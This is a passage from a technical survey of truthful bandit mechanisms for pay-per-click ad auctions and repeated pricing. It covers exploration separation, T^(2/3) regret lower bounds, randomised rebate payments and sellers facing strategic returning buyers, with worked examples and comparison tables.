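The proof relies on exploration not depending on the bids. Suppose two advertisers compete over a million rounds. If both bid 1 and their click rates are 50% and 51%, the auctioneer needs on the order of 10,000 displays to find out which ad is better. If she explores much less than that, she may show the worse ad for a large share of the run, losing 0.01 in each of those rounds and several thousand in total. Suppose instead that both click rates are 50%, but one advertiser bids 1 and the other 0.5. UCB would soon stop showing the low bidder's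 ad. An exploration-separated rule has to give that ad as many trial displays as in the first market, and the auctioneer loses 0.25 on each one. In at least one of these markets, she loses an amount of order T^(2/3) over T rounds.

The disadvantage is even greater in easy markets, where one ad is clearly best. Suppose that the best ad beats the second-best by a fixed fraction δ of the highest value per click. An ordinary bandit algorithm then has regret of only about (k/δ) · log T, while keeping its T^(1/2) guarantee in harder markets. An exploration-separated rule cannot achieve both. If its worst-case regret grows as T^γ, with γ below 1, its regret in easy markets can grow as fast as about δ · T^(2(1−γ)). For a rule with the best worst-case rate, γ is 2/3 and the exponent in easy markets is also 2/3. With two ads, a δ of 0.25 and a billion rounds, the two expressions are about 170 for the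 bandit algorithm and 250,000 for the exploration-separated rule, ignoring constants. The auctioneer could explore less, but this would increase regret when the ads are close in value. For example, lowering the exponent in easy markets to 1/2 raises the worst-case exponent to at least 3/4.

### The same limit for revenue

Devanur and Kakade (2009), in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, independently found the same limit for an auctioneer who cares about revenue. Their benchmark is the expected revenue of a second-price auction run with known click rates. In each round, this revenue equals the second-highest product of bid and click rate.

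Wrong click-rate estimates can reduce revenue even when the auctioneer shows the right ad. *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions* (Feng, Liaw and Zhou, 2023) gives an example with two ads that both have a click rate of 0.5 and are worth 1 and 2 per click. With correct estimates, the second ad wins and pays 1 per click, so revenue is 0.5 per display. If the auctioneer overestimates the second ad's click rate as 0.8, it still wins but pays 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 per click, and revenue falls to 0.3125 per display.

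Devanur and Kakade's auction also charges nothing while it explores, and it never updates its click-rate estimates afterward. Advertisers may change their bids from round to round, and each later round is an ordinary second-price auction that uses those fixed estimates. Revenue regret with n advertisers grows as n^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

For two advertisers, Devanur and Kakade proved that no scale-free truthful auction that shows an ad in every round can improve on T^(2/3). They call a round competitive for an advertiser if she could win it by bidding enough. As in the argument above, a click on her rival's ad in a competitive round cannot affect later allocations, because the auctioneer could not calculate her payment if she outbid the rival. The auctioneer can therefore learn about the rival only in rounds that the advertiser could not win at any bid. The rival pays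 nothing in these rounds, because she would win them however little she bid. The auctioneer needs on the order of T^(2/3) of these free rounds to learn the click rate of the rival's ad precisely enough. Devanur and Kakade call the extra factor of T^(1/6), compared with an ordinary bandit algorithm, the price of truthfulness.

The bound holds even if each advertiser bids only once, the auction collects payments only at the end, and truthful bidding is not optimal for a small fraction of click sequences. In practice, advertisers who can change their bids might take part only in the free rounds. Devanur and Kakade suggest choosing those rounds at random so nobody can predict them.

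The auctioneer can beat the benchmark on revenue, though not on welfare. Feng and colleagues show that if values stay fixed and the best ad leads by a constant margin, a truthful two-phase auction can earn more than a second-price auction that knows the click rates, by an amount proportional to T. This is consistent with the lower bound, which relies on two ads whose difference shrinks as T grows. Their other auction, a UCB design for advertisers who think only about the current round, also beats the benchmark under these conditions. It seldom shows the second-best ad, so its optimistic estimate for that ad stays too high, and the winner pays more per click than she would if the auctioneer knew the true click rates.

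### What remains unproved with more advertisers

With three or more advertisers, exploration separation is no longer necessary. Suppose A's bid determines whether B's or C's ad appears in a round, and whether that ad is clicked affects only how B and C share later rounds. A's payment does not depend on the click, and B and C cannot change which ad appears in that round, so the auctioneer sees every click needed to compute the payments. Babaioff and colleagues call a rule weakly separated if no advertiser whose later rounds depend on the click in an influential round can change that round's ad by raising her bid. They proved that, for any number of advertisers, a non-degenerate deterministic rule has payments that make it truthful and normalized if and only if it is pointwise monotone and weakly separated. The rule need not be scale-free.

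However, their proof of the regret bound needs full exploration separation. To derive this from weak separation, they assume that the rule is scale-free and that changing one advertiser's bid never moves a round from a second advertiser to a third. The second assumption, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, always holds with two advertisers but excludes the example with A, B and C. If they keep this assumption but drop scale-freeness, they get a lower bound that is still of order T^(2/3) for large enough values but no longer grows with k. In 2013, they still listed as an open question whether a truthful deterministic auction with three or more advertisers could do better by violating independence of irrelevant alternatives.

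The result for two advertisers does not automatically extend to three, because the auctioneer must show an ad in every round. The obvious proof would add a dummy ad that never gets clicks to a market with two real ads, then run a low-regret auction for three advertisers. This would give an auction for two that beats the bound, a contradiction. But whenever the original auction picks the dummy, the auctioneer must show a real ad instead, and these extra displays can give advertisers a reason to lie.

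Das Sarma, Gujar and Narahari (2010), in *Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions*, study pages with several advertising positions. They show that if each ad can have a separate, unrelated click rate in every position, truthful auctions have regret proportional to T, so the average loss per round never shrinks. If each click rate is instead the product of a factor for the ad and a factor for the position, their experiments suggest that regret grows as T^(2/3), but for auctions that are truthful only in expectation. Devanur and Kakade reach the same rate for revenue if the auctioneer already knows how click rates fall from one position to the next.

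All these lower bounds apply to auctions that must be truthful for every click sequence, or nearly every one. Choosing at random among exploration-separated rules does not help if the auction must be truthful for every outcome of the random choice. Randomised payments that make truthful bidding best only on average can avoid the bounds.

### Auctions that do not separate

An auctioneer can also settle for truthfulness within each round. She sets her click-rate estimates before seeing the round's bids and then runs a second-price auction, so an advertiser who ignores the future has no reason to lie. She can keep improving the estimates with every click. Zhang and Luo (2023), in *Online Learning in Contextual Second-Price Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, show that revenue regret can then grow only as T^(1/2), even when the set of ads and their click rates change with each query. They consider explore-then-commit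 impractical, and they do not think it reasonable to require truthfulness over all rounds when click rates depend partly on users' queries, which advertisers do not control.

Whether this is safe depends on how far ahead advertisers look. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili, 2025) studies a large Asian app store that auctions one sponsored position for each keyword and keeps learning as it sells. The store uses Thompson sampling. It draws an install rate for each app at random from its current probability distribution for that rate, then ranks the apps by bid times the drawn rate. Rashid and colleagues fitted a model in which bidders may care about later auctions, and estimated that the vast majority put no weight on the future, so truthfulness within a round is enough for those bidders.

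Their results also show that an auctioneer may explore to raise revenue as well as to learn. The store must choose a starting estimate for the install rate of new apps, whose median rate is 0.0013. In simulations based on the store's data, a starting estimate of 0.002 created the most total value, but an estimate of 0.1 brought in about 32% more revenue. The higher estimate often lifts a new app to second place, which raises the price the established winner pays.

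## Can randomisation or weaker truthfulness lower the cost of exploration?

The T^(2/3) limit arises because an auctioneer cannot see the clicks on which the correct payments depend. *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) lowers regret to about T^(1/2) by charging random amounts that are correct on average, so the auctioneer never has to work out the correct payment. Two later designs avoid random payments, but one ignores small differences between ads and the other tolerates small gains from lying.

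### Payments that are right on average

The payment formula charges an advertiser her bid times her clicks, minus the integral of her clicks over all lower bids. For a bid of b, that integral equals b times the average number of clicks she would get at a bid drawn uniformly at random between 0 and b. An auctioneer can therefore estimate it by drawing one such bid, running the allocation rule on it and multiplying the resulting clicks by b. The estimate is right on average, though any single one may be far off. This method was already known for auctions in which the auctioneer can rerun the allocation rule for each participant. A pay-per-click auctioneer can't rerun the rule, because each user is shown only one ad.

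The reduction of Babaioff and colleagues uses a single run both to allocate the rounds and to estimate the payments:

1. The auctioneer collects the bids.
2. For each advertiser separately, she keeps the bid with probability 1 − μ. With a small probability μ, she replaces it with a random lower bid.
3. She runs the allocation rule once, on the modified bids, and shows the ads it selects.
4. She charges each advertiser her original bid for every click. If she lowered an advertiser's bid, she also gives that advertiser a rebate of 1/μ times the charge.

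Dividing by μ makes up for how rarely the auctioneer gives a rebate. But lowering bids at random changes the allocation rule, and the payments must be correct for the changed rule. If the auctioneer adjusted her random draws to suit the changed rule, the rule would change again. Babaioff and colleagues solve this with a repeated draw. After drawing a lower bid, say 7, the auctioneer treats it as a new bid, which she again keeps with probability 1 − μ and lowers with probability μ. The run then has the same distribution as if the advertiser had bid 7, so the advertiser's clicks are a fair sample of what the changed rule gives to a bid of 7. The auctioneer can get the same effect in one step by multiplying any bid she lowers by u^(1/(1−μ)), where u is a random number between 0 and 1.

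In the two-round auction from the previous section, A bids 10 and B bids 6. A gets two clicks with any bid above 6. With a bid below 6, she would get one click or none, depending on whether the user would click on B's ad in round 1. She owes either 6 or 12 depending on that click, which the auctioneer does not see. The auctioneer now applies the reduction to A's bid, with μ = 10%, and leaves B's bid unchanged. A negative number is a payment to A.

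| Bid used for A | Probability | A's payment if the user would click on B's ad | A's payment if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, unchanged | 90% | 20 | 20 |
| Between 6 and 10 | 3.7% | −180 | −180 |
| Below 6 | 6.3% | 0 | −90 |
| Average | | 11.37 | 5.68 |

A's payment depends on B's ad only when the lowered bid is below 6. In that case the auctioneer has shown B's ad and seen whether the user clicked, so she no longer needs any click that she did not observe. The averages are slightly below 12 and 6 because they are the correct payments for the changed rule, which gives A slightly fewer clicks. With μ = 1%, they would be 11.94 and 5.97, but the largest payment to A would rise from 180 to 1,980.

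Lying no longer helps A on average. Suppose she values a click at 10 and the user in round 1 would not click on B's ad. Bidding 5 would get her one click for an average payment of zero, a gain of 10, while bidding honestly would gain her 13.69 on average. An honest advertiser also never loses money, whatever the random draws, because she never pays more than her bid for a click.

### Finding a monotone learning rule

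With n advertisers, the auctioneer leaves all bids unchanged with probability at least 1 − nμ. If values are at most 1, the reduction therefore loses at most nμT in total welfare. Babaioff and colleagues set μ to 1/T, which limits this loss to n. The auctioneer then needs only a low-regret bandit algorithm that is monotone in the bids. The kind of monotonicity determines the kind of truthfulness.

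UCB1, a standard version of UCB, is monotone on average over the clicks. If click rates are constant, drawing click results round by round is statistically the same as giving each ad its own stack of results, which the auctioneer uses in order as she shows the ad. A higher bid raises an ad's score, so at every point in the run the ad has been shown at least as often as it would have been with a lower bid. It has therefore used at least as much of the same stack and received at least as many clicks.

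For a particular click table, however, a higher bid can backfire, as in the previous section, where an advertiser wins round 1, gets no click and so loses round 2. With UCB1, honest bidding is therefore best only on average over the clicks and the auctioneer's random draws, and an advertiser may regret bidding honestly once she sees the clicks. The guarantee also relies on constant click rates.

To remove this weakness, Babaioff and colleagues designed a rule called NewCB. Ads take turns in a fixed rotation, and the auctioneer keeps a lower and an upper bound on each ad's value per display. She permanently drops an ad once its upper bound falls below another ad's lower bound. Suppose A's click rate lies between 2% and 4% and B's between 2% and 3%. With bids of 10 and 6, A's ad is worth between 0.20 and 0.40 per display and B's between 0.12 and 0.18, so the auctioneer drops B's ad. If A had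 bid 8, the lower bound for A's ad would be 0.16 and B's ad would stay in. When a dropped ad's turn comes, the auctioneer shows the first remaining ad on a fixed list and ignores the result when updating her estimates.

The auctioneer learns about an ad only from that ad's turns, and bids cannot affect when those turns come. A higher bid can only keep an advertiser's ad in for longer and remove her rivals' ads sooner, so she still wins every round she would have won with a lower bid, whatever the click table. Combined with the reduction, NewCB makes honest bidding best for every click table, averaging only over the auctioneer's random draws.

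Both rules have welfare regret of about √(nT), up to a logarithmic factor, and match the logarithmic regret of ordinary bandit algorithms in easy markets. These regret bounds assume constant click rates, even where the truthfulness guarantee doesn't need that assumption. In 2015, Babaioff and colleagues listed as an open question whether monotone rules could match the best bandit algorithms when click rates change arbitrarily.

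### The cost of random payments

The reduction concentrates an advertiser's reward for honesty in a very unlikely event. Suppose μ is one in a million and an advertiser who bids 0.5 gets 30,000 clicks over a million rounds. In almost every run, she pays her full bid for every click, 15,000 in total, so she gains nothing if she bid honestly. If the auctioneer happens to lower her bid and she still gets those clicks, she receives about 15 billion. An advertiser who dislikes risk, or who doubts that the auctioneer could pay, would have good reason to bid less than her value.

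The auctioneer can make the payments less extreme by lowering bids more often. If she sets μ to 1/√(nT), the reduction loses at most √(nT), about as much as the learning rule itself. With two advertisers and a million rounds, the largest payment to the advertiser in this example then falls to about 21 million. But she gives up the much lower regret in easy markets, and her revenue can still be negative in some runs. Babaioff and colleagues suggest she can spread this risk by running many independent auctions. Payments were more extreme in an earlier construction, which could charge an advertiser up to (4n)^T times her bid, or about a billion times with two advertisers and ten rounds.

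Wilkens and Sivan (2012), in *Single-Call Mechanisms*, proved that no reduction can do better if it runs the allocation rule only once and works for every bounded monotone rule. Suppose such a reduction must leave all bids unchanged with at least a given probability, or preserve at least a given share of welfare or revenue. If this minimum is above 1/e, about 37%, the reduction of Babaioff and colleagues minimises both the variance of payments and the maximum payment, each measured relative to what the clicks are worth at the advertiser's bid.

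This is because the auctioneer can learn what a lower bid would have brought only by sometimes running the auction with a lower bid. The less often the auctioneer does so, the larger the rebate must be each time. With two advertisers, if both bids are left unchanged in 99% of runs, the auctioneer may have to pay an advertiser almost 200 times what that advertiser's clicks are worth at her bid. But this is the worst case over all monotone rules, so a reduction designed for one particular rule might do better. Babaioff and colleagues conjecture that no such reduction can do better for bandit auctions.

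Wilkens and Sivan also give a single-run version of VCG, for participants whose preferences cannot be described by one number. The auctioneer occasionally ignores a participant instead of lowering her bid. In the VCG example from the first section, B and C receive a total value of 800 without A and 300 with her, so A owes 500. Suppose the auctioneer ignores A with probability 10% and never ignores the others. The auctioneer pays A 300 after including her and charges her 9 × 800 = 7,200 after ignoring her. A's average payment is 450, which is correct for a rule that includes her 90% of the time. In this version, the participant bears the risk, since she may owe a large sum for an auction in which she received nothing.

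### Ignoring small gaps

Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues (2017), in *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret*, consider such variable payments a serious deterrent. They keep the payments deterministic and change how regret is measured. The auctioneer chooses a gap Δ in value per display that she is willing to ignore. Δ-regret counts the loss in a round only if the ad shown is worse than the best ad by at least Δ.

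Their mechanism, Δ-UCB, is an explore-then-commit auction despite its name. It shows the K ads in turn for free for 8K · v² · log T / Δ² rounds, where v is the maximum value per click. It then chooses and charges a winner as in the two-phase auction of the previous section, but with optimistic estimates of the click rates. Honest bidding is again a dominant strategy for every click table, and Δ-regret grows only as log T. Padmanabhan and colleagues prove the same for pages with several advertising positions, if the auctioneer already knows how likely users are to notice each position.

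This does not contradict the T^(2/3) lower bound, because ordinary regret can still be proportional to T. With two ads, values of at most 1, a million rounds and a Δ of 0.1, the auctioneer explores for about 22,000 rounds. If the better ad leads by 0.09, she may choose the wrong one and lose about 88,000 over the remaining rounds, none of which counts as Δ-regret. A smaller Δ prevents this but lengthens exploration: at 0.01, the formula gives about 2.2 million free rounds, more than the whole run. If Δ shrinks as T^(−1/3), ordinary regret is again about T^(2/3).

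Padmanabhan and colleagues argue that the lower bound relies on the gap between two ads shrinking as the run gets longer, and that this seldom happens in practice. If the best ad leads by more than Δ, ordinary regret is logarithmic too. But the auctioneer must choose Δ before seeing any clicks, so she already needs a good idea of the gap.

### Freezing payments while the allocation keeps learning

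Frozen-payment UCB, the approximately truthful procurement auction of Chen and colleagues, keeps the ordinary measure of regret. Each producer reports her cost once, as a number between 0 and 1. For the first M rounds, the operator tries producers regardless of their reports and pays 1 each time. It then uses this data to estimate the highest cost at which each producer would still be the best choice, and pays her that amount whenever it selects her later. The estimates behind these payments stay fixed, but the operator keeps selecting producers by UCB and learning from the results.

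Chen and colleagues set M to about √(ngT) for n producers and g conditions. If producers report honestly, welfare regret is then also about √(ngT), the same rate as for ordinary UCB. A producer's report does not affect her price, but it affects how often the operator selects her, so lying can be profitable when the frozen price is wrong.

For example, suppose the correct price is 0.50 but the frozen price is 0.54. The operator should not select a producer with a cost of 0.52, but she would earn 0.02 each time it did, so she gains by reporting a lower cost. If the frozen price is instead 0.46, a producer with a cost of 0.48 loses 0.02 each time the operator selects her, so she gains by reporting a higher cost. An honest producer can therefore lose money in some rounds.

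With n and g fixed, errors in the frozen prices are about 1/√M, or T^(−1/4). The average gain from lying is at most of this order per round, which adds up to at most order T^(3/4) over the whole run. For a million rounds, the per-round bound is about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms.

This guarantee also requires UCB to make few mistakes when the producer is honest, since each mistake may deprive her of a profitable round. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that in every condition the best choice, which may be to select nobody, beats the next best by a margin of about T^(−3/8). For a million rounds this is about 0.006, but with three producers and three conditions the other factors in their formula raise it to about 0.07, not counting a constant they leave unspecified. They show that smaller margins are rare if costs and values vary smoothly at random.

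Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound for mechanisms that set prices using at most M observations, all collected without regard to the reports. The gain from lying plus a constant times regret must be at least of order

M + (T − M)/√M.

The first term arises because M rounds of exploration that ignore the reports must sometimes select the wrong producer. The second arises because M observations cannot distinguish values that differ by about 1/√M. Producers whose costs are that close to the correct price will either gain by lying or be selected at the wrong times. If regret grows as T^(1/2), M can be at most about T^(1/2), so the total gain from lying can reach about T^(3/4). Chen and colleagues measure this gain as if a producer could see the exploration data before choosing her report. The bound does not cover mechanisms that keep updating their prices with later data, such as the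 random rebates of Babaioff and colleagues.

In simulations with three producers and three conditions, frozen-payment UCB had an average regret of 528 over a million rounds when producers reported honestly, compared with 5,235 for explore-then-commit. Chen and colleagues also searched for profitable lies, giving producers more information than they would have in practice. Over 50,000 rounds, lying raised frozen-payment UCB's average regret from 370 to 805 (standard error 324), while explore-then-commit with honest reports averaged 712. From 200,000 rounds on, lying made almost no difference. The simulations used a single set of costs and values, and removed random noise from the results after the exploration phase.

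The table compares these designs with the two-phase auction from the previous section. Regret is in welfare and leaves out logarithmic factors, except in the row for Δ-UCB.

| Mechanism | When honesty is best | Regret | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase auction | For every click table | T^(2/3) | Faster learning |
| Reduction with UCB1 | On average over clicks and random draws | T^(1/2) | Predictable payments, and honesty for every click table |
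| Reduction with NewCB | For every click table, on average over random draws | T^(1/2) | Predictable payments |
| Δ-UCB | For every click table | log T in Δ-regret, up to Δ · T in ordinary regret | Any gain from telling apart ads that differ by less than Δ |
| Frozen-payment UCB | Approximately, with an average gain from lying of about T^(−1/4) if the margin condition holds | T^(1/2) if reports are honest | Exact truthfulness, and protection from losses in every round |

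## What if the same buyers return and can lie now for better prices later?

Ordinary bandit algorithms such as UCB and Exp3 do not protect a seller from a returning buyer who refuses prices below her value to get lower ones later. Suppose a good is worth 1 to the buyer in every round, and she refuses every price above 0.1. Higher prices bring in nothing, so the algorithm soon charges about 0.1 in almost every round. Over a million rounds, the seller earns about 100,000, while a buyer who accepted any price up to 1 would have paid close to a million. As Amin and colleagues point out, the algorithm's regret guarantee still holds, because no fixed price would have earned more given her responses. An algorithm with lower regret would reach the low price sooner.

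Strategic regret, which they propose instead, compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer. The actual buyer knows the seller's algorithm and gives whatever answers suit her best. If her value is always v, strategic regret is

vT − Σ aₜpₜ,

where pₜ is the price in round t and aₜ is 1 if she accepts and 0 if she refuses. In the example, ordinary regret is close to zero and strategic regret is about 900,000.

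### The buyer's horizon

In this model, the seller cares equally about revenue in every round, but the buyer may care less about later rounds. She multiplies her gain in round t by a discount factor γₜ, which never rises. The sum of these factors, T_γ, is her horizon. If each round matters to her 99% as much as the one before, her horizon is at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, however many rounds there are. If she doesn't discount, her horizon is T, the number of rounds.

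For a buyer with a fixed value, Amin and colleagues propose an algorithm called Monotone, which starts at a price of 1, multiplies the price by a constant slightly below 1 after each refusal, and leaves it unchanged after each acceptance. The buyer's best strategy is to refuse for a while and then accept in every remaining round. For a million rounds, their formula lowers the price by about 0.1% per refusal. Suppose the buyer's value is 0.5 and her discount factor is 0.99 per round. Refusing once more costs her the current round's gain but saves her 0.1% of the price in every later round. After discounting, those later savings are worth as much to her as saving 0.1% in 99 rounds now, or about 10% of the price. She therefore starts accepting when the price falls to about 0.455, where her gain per round is about 10% of the price. The seller loses 0.045 per round from then on, or about 45,000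 in total. In general, Monotone's strategic regret is at most of order T_γ · T^(1/2).

Their other algorithm, Phased, allows the buyer's value to vary randomly from round to round. It repeats explore-then-commit on a fixed list of prices, in phases that double in length. The seller ignores the buyer's answers after exploration, so she has no reason to lie then. Exploration provides data and also deters lying, because a lie during exploration can lower her price only once exploration ends. If that is 1,000 rounds away and her discount factor is 0.99, a saving then is worth only 0.004% of the same saving today.

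In a long phase of L rounds, Phased explores each price for about L^α rounds, where α is a parameter between 0 and 1. Ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the price list, regret is about T^α + T_γ^(1/α), where T_γ is the buyer's horizon. More exploration loses more sales, while less exploration gives patient buyers more opportunity to lie. If T_γ is T^(1/4), for example, setting α to 1/2 makes both terms T^(1/2).

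Amin and colleagues also proved that every pricing algorithm has strategic regret of at least T_γ/12 against some buyer. They reduce the whole run to a single sale. The seller asks for the buyer's value, works out how a buyer with that value would play the run, and gives her the outcome of one round, picked at random with probabilities proportional to the discount factors. She gains nothing on average by misreporting, because she would get the outcome of a strategy that she could have played in the run but that was no better for her. The single sale is therefore truthful on average. But no truthful sale can earn nearly the full value from every buyer. A posted price of 0.5, for example, earns nothing from a buyer whose value is just below 0.5 and only half of what a buyer with a value of 1 would pay. Random prices help, but for some value the seller still loses at least 0.1. The loss over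 the whole run is therefore at least proportional to the buyer's horizon.

If the buyer is fully patient, her horizon is T, so the average loss per round never shrinks. The seller can still learn her values by posting random prices that ignore her past answers, since she then has no reason to lie. But the seller can't profit from this knowledge, because she will change her answers as soon as prices depend on them.

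### Making refusals expensive

In *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Mohri and Muñoz Medina show that a seller who knows the discount factor can improve Monotone by choosing smaller steps. In the example, steps of 0.01% cut the loss to about 8,400. But any rule that only lowers the price until the first acceptance and then keeps it has regret of at least order T^(1/2), even if the buyer is honest. Small steps lead to many refusals before the first sale, while large steps may fix the price well below the buyer's value.

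Their alternative is to penalise refusals. When the buyer refuses a price p, the seller repeats it until she has refused it r times. Suppose lying could lower later prices by at most d. If she accepts, she gains v − p now and need not lose anything later. If she refuses, she gets nothing for r rounds and at most v − p + d in each round after that. With a constant discount factor γ, lying can pay only if

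v − p < (v − p + d) · γ^r/(1 − γ).

Because γ^r shrinks exponentially, a long enough penalty makes the right-hand side as small as the seller likes. Suppose the same buyer, with a value of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, could eventually bring the price down from 0.4 to 0.3 by refusing it. Accepting 0.4 gains her 0.1 immediately. The lower price would be worth up to 19.8 to her if it came after one refusal, 0.98 after 300 refusals and 0.099 after 528, when she would gain more by accepting than by lying.

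The seller also loses revenue when a penalty follows an honest refusal, since nothing sells for r rounds. Mohri and Muñoz Medina therefore add penalties to Kleinberg and Leighton's cautious search, in which an honest buyer refuses only about log log T times. The search never goes above a price the buyer has refused, so a successful lie lowers the price permanently. The penalty has to grow with the length of the run to make such lies unprofitable in nearly all cases. The resulting regret is of order T_γ · log T · log log T.

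*On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) explains why a penalty of fixed length cannot work with such a search. A buyer whose value is barely above the offered price gains almost nothing by accepting it, now or later, because the price never falls below one she has accepted. She therefore prefers to lie no matter how long the penalty is, and if the run is long enough, the seller's loss is proportional to T.

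Drutsa solved this by letting the price rise again after a refusal. The seller first imposes the penalty, then charges the last accepted price for a while, and then raises it in smaller steps, going past the refused price if the buyer keeps accepting. Under this scheme a lie only delays a higher price, so the penalty can depend on the discount factor alone. The period at the last accepted price lasts about as many rounds as there are steps between 0 and 1, and that price is within two steps of the buyer's value, so the seller loses at most 2 in each such period. For a given discount factor, regret grows only as log log T, the best possible rate even with honest buyers. Drutsa also found a version for fairly patient buyers that never lowers the price, and its regret grows at the same rate.

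The table applies these results to the example buyer over a million rounds. The first two losses follow from her best strategy, and the other two are upper bounds.

| Pricing rule | Growth of strategic regret | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | T_γ · T^(1/2) | about 45,000 |
| Monotone, with steps chosen for the discount factor | (T_γ · T)^(1/2) | about 8,400 |
| Cautious search with penalties | T_γ · log T · log log T | at most 4,100 |
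| Drutsa's search | log log T for a given discount factor | at most 1,700 |

### Several returning bidders

Rivals make a bidder's lies harder to analyse, because she can't be sure that accepting a price will win her the item or that refusing it will make it cheaper later. Drutsa (2019), in *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders*, avoids much of this uncertainty by dealing with one bidder at a time. In each round, the seller picks one bidder and sets the others' reserves so high that they would never pay them. With values of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a reserve of 100 is enough, since even getting every later item free would not make up for paying it. The chosen bidder faces an ordinary posted price. The seller runs a separate search for each bidder and drops those who clearly don't have the highest value. Regret again grows as log log T, but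 it is also proportional to the number of bidders. Drutsa leaves open whether a better method could avoid this.

These searches require each bidder's value to stay the same, but an advertiser's value for an ad position usually depends on the user and the page. *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* (Golrezaei, Javanmard and Mirrokni, 2020) models each bidder's value as a weighted sum of observable features plus random noise. The weights differ between bidders, and the seller has to learn them to set a reserve price for each one.

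Their policies reduce the incentive to lie in two ways. The seller updates the reserve rule only at the start of each episode, and episodes get longer over time, so an impatient bidder waits a long time for any benefit from a lie. The seller also learns from who won each auction and ignores the size of the bids. Suppose a bidder with a value of 10 faces a reserve of 5 and a rival's bid of 4. If she bids 6 instead of 10, she still wins and pays 5, so the seller's data don't change. To affect later reserves, she has to lose an auction she wanted to win or win one she would rather have lost.

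If the seller knows the distribution of the noise, revenue regret grows as the square of log T, compared with a seller who also knows the weights. If the distribution is unknown but fixed and belongs to a known family, regret grows as T^(1/2), up to logarithmic factors. If the distribution changes over time, regret grows as T^(2/3), against a benchmark that chooses reserves for the worst distribution in a known set. Regret grows faster in the last two cases because the noise distribution is unknown. For a given discount factor, lying adds only terms that grow more slowly with T, but these terms increase without limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

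With several strategic bidders, there may be many Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no bidder can gain by changing only her own. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2025) gives a guarantee that covers all of them, even if features and values follow an arbitrary sequence. The seller learns from a secret random sample of rounds, so each bid has little effect on later prices. In a small fraction ε of rounds, the seller also posts a random price, which lowers the expected payoff from bidding far from the true value. Regret is εT plus a term that grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round does not vanish for a fixed ε, and reducing ε makes the computation much slower. Privacy-based methods also limit each bid's influence.

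Another approach is to set each bidder's reserve using only the other bidders' bids, so she can't lower her reserve by bidding less. As Golrezaei and colleagues describe it, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2017) used this idea for bidders who are as patient as the seller. Their policy can get as close as the seller likes to the expected revenue of the best auction for a known value distribution. But if it earns 99% of that revenue, regret is still proportional to T. It also assumes that all bidders' values come from the same distribution. If one advertiser values the items much more than the others do, their bids are a poor guide to what she would pay.

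### When the bidder looks further ahead than the seller

A patient bidder can manipulate a seller who keeps re-estimating reserves from recent bids without considering how bidders will respond. Nedelec and colleagues analyse a second-price auction in which the seller sets each bidder's reserve to the price that would earn the most from her past bids. If a bidder's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and she bids honestly, her reserve is 0.5. If she had no rivals, she could bid close to zero in every auction and soon win every item for almost nothing, but with rivals she would lose nearly every auction that way.

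She can instead bid her true value x when it is at least 0.5 and 0.25/(1 − x) when it is lower. She then bids 0.25 for an item worth nothing to her and 0.417 for one worth 0.4. For any reserve p between 0.25 and 0.5, her bid reaches p with probability 0.25/p, so a seller who considers only her bids expects to earn 0.25 from every reserve in this range. Nedelec and colleagues assume that the seller then picks the lowest, 0.25. She sometimes overpays for low-value items, but she wins more of the items worth between 0.25 and 0.5 to her and often pays less for the most valuable ones.

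Against one honest rival with the same value distribution, this strategy raises her average gain per auction by 57%, from 0.083 to 0.132, while her average payment stays the same. She doesn't need to know anything about the rival's bids. If she knows the distribution of those bids, the best strategy of this type raises her gain by 76%. With that strategy, she overbids when her value is low, underbids when it is middling and bids honestly when it is high. Against three honest rivals, the two strategies raise her gain by only 20% and 21%.

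If all bidders have the same value distribution and use strategies of this type, there is a single symmetric equilibrium, in which the seller and the bidders earn what they would without reserve prices. For example, with two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the seller's revenue per auction falls from 0.417 with honest bids to 0.333. To manipulate reserves this way, bidders need to know how the seller calculates them, though in later work they replace some of this knowledge with experimentation.

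### Are buyers less patient than sellers?

All the slowly growing regret bounds above require buyers to discount the future more than the seller does. Amin and colleagues justify this assumption with examples from advertising. Advertisers want to quickly reach people who recently visited their website, and an ad for a film is almost worthless long after its release. The film example does suggest a short horizon, because the campaign ends. The website example is less convincing, because an advertiser who wants to reach today's visitors quickly will want the same next month and has good reason to care what those ads will cost.

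Ordinary time preference also makes little difference when auctions are frequent. Suppose an advertiser takes part in a million auctions a day and values a gain a year from now 10% less than the same gain today. Over that year, her horizon T_γ is about 95% of the number of rounds, so the lower bound of T_γ/12 is almost as high as for a fully patient buyer.

The evidence on how buyers actually behave is mixed. Mohri and Muñoz Medina cite a 2007 study by Edelman and Ostrovsky that found consistent signs of strategic bidding by advertisers. But the app-store bidders that Rashid and colleagues studied mostly seemed to ignore the future.

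Vanunts and Drutsa (2018), in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*, drop the assumption for a buyer whose fixed value is drawn from a distribution the seller knows. They argue that equal discounting is a reasonable starting point because factors such as inflation affect both sides alike. In that case, the seller can do no better than to post the best single-round price in every round, so adjusting prices to the buyer's answers gains nothing. If the buyer discounts more than the seller, the seller can earn more by changing prices over time. The best prices then depend on both discount rates and the value distribution, and usually have to be found numerically.

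A seller who is less patient than the buyer can also gain by asking for all the money in advance. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the buyer discounts by 10% per round, so that receiving an item every round forever is worth ten times her value for one item. Charging 5 in the first round and nothing afterwards attracts the same buyers as a constant price of 0.5. It earns 2.5 on average, all of it immediately. If the seller discounts by 20% per round, the constant price is worth only 1.25 to the seller.

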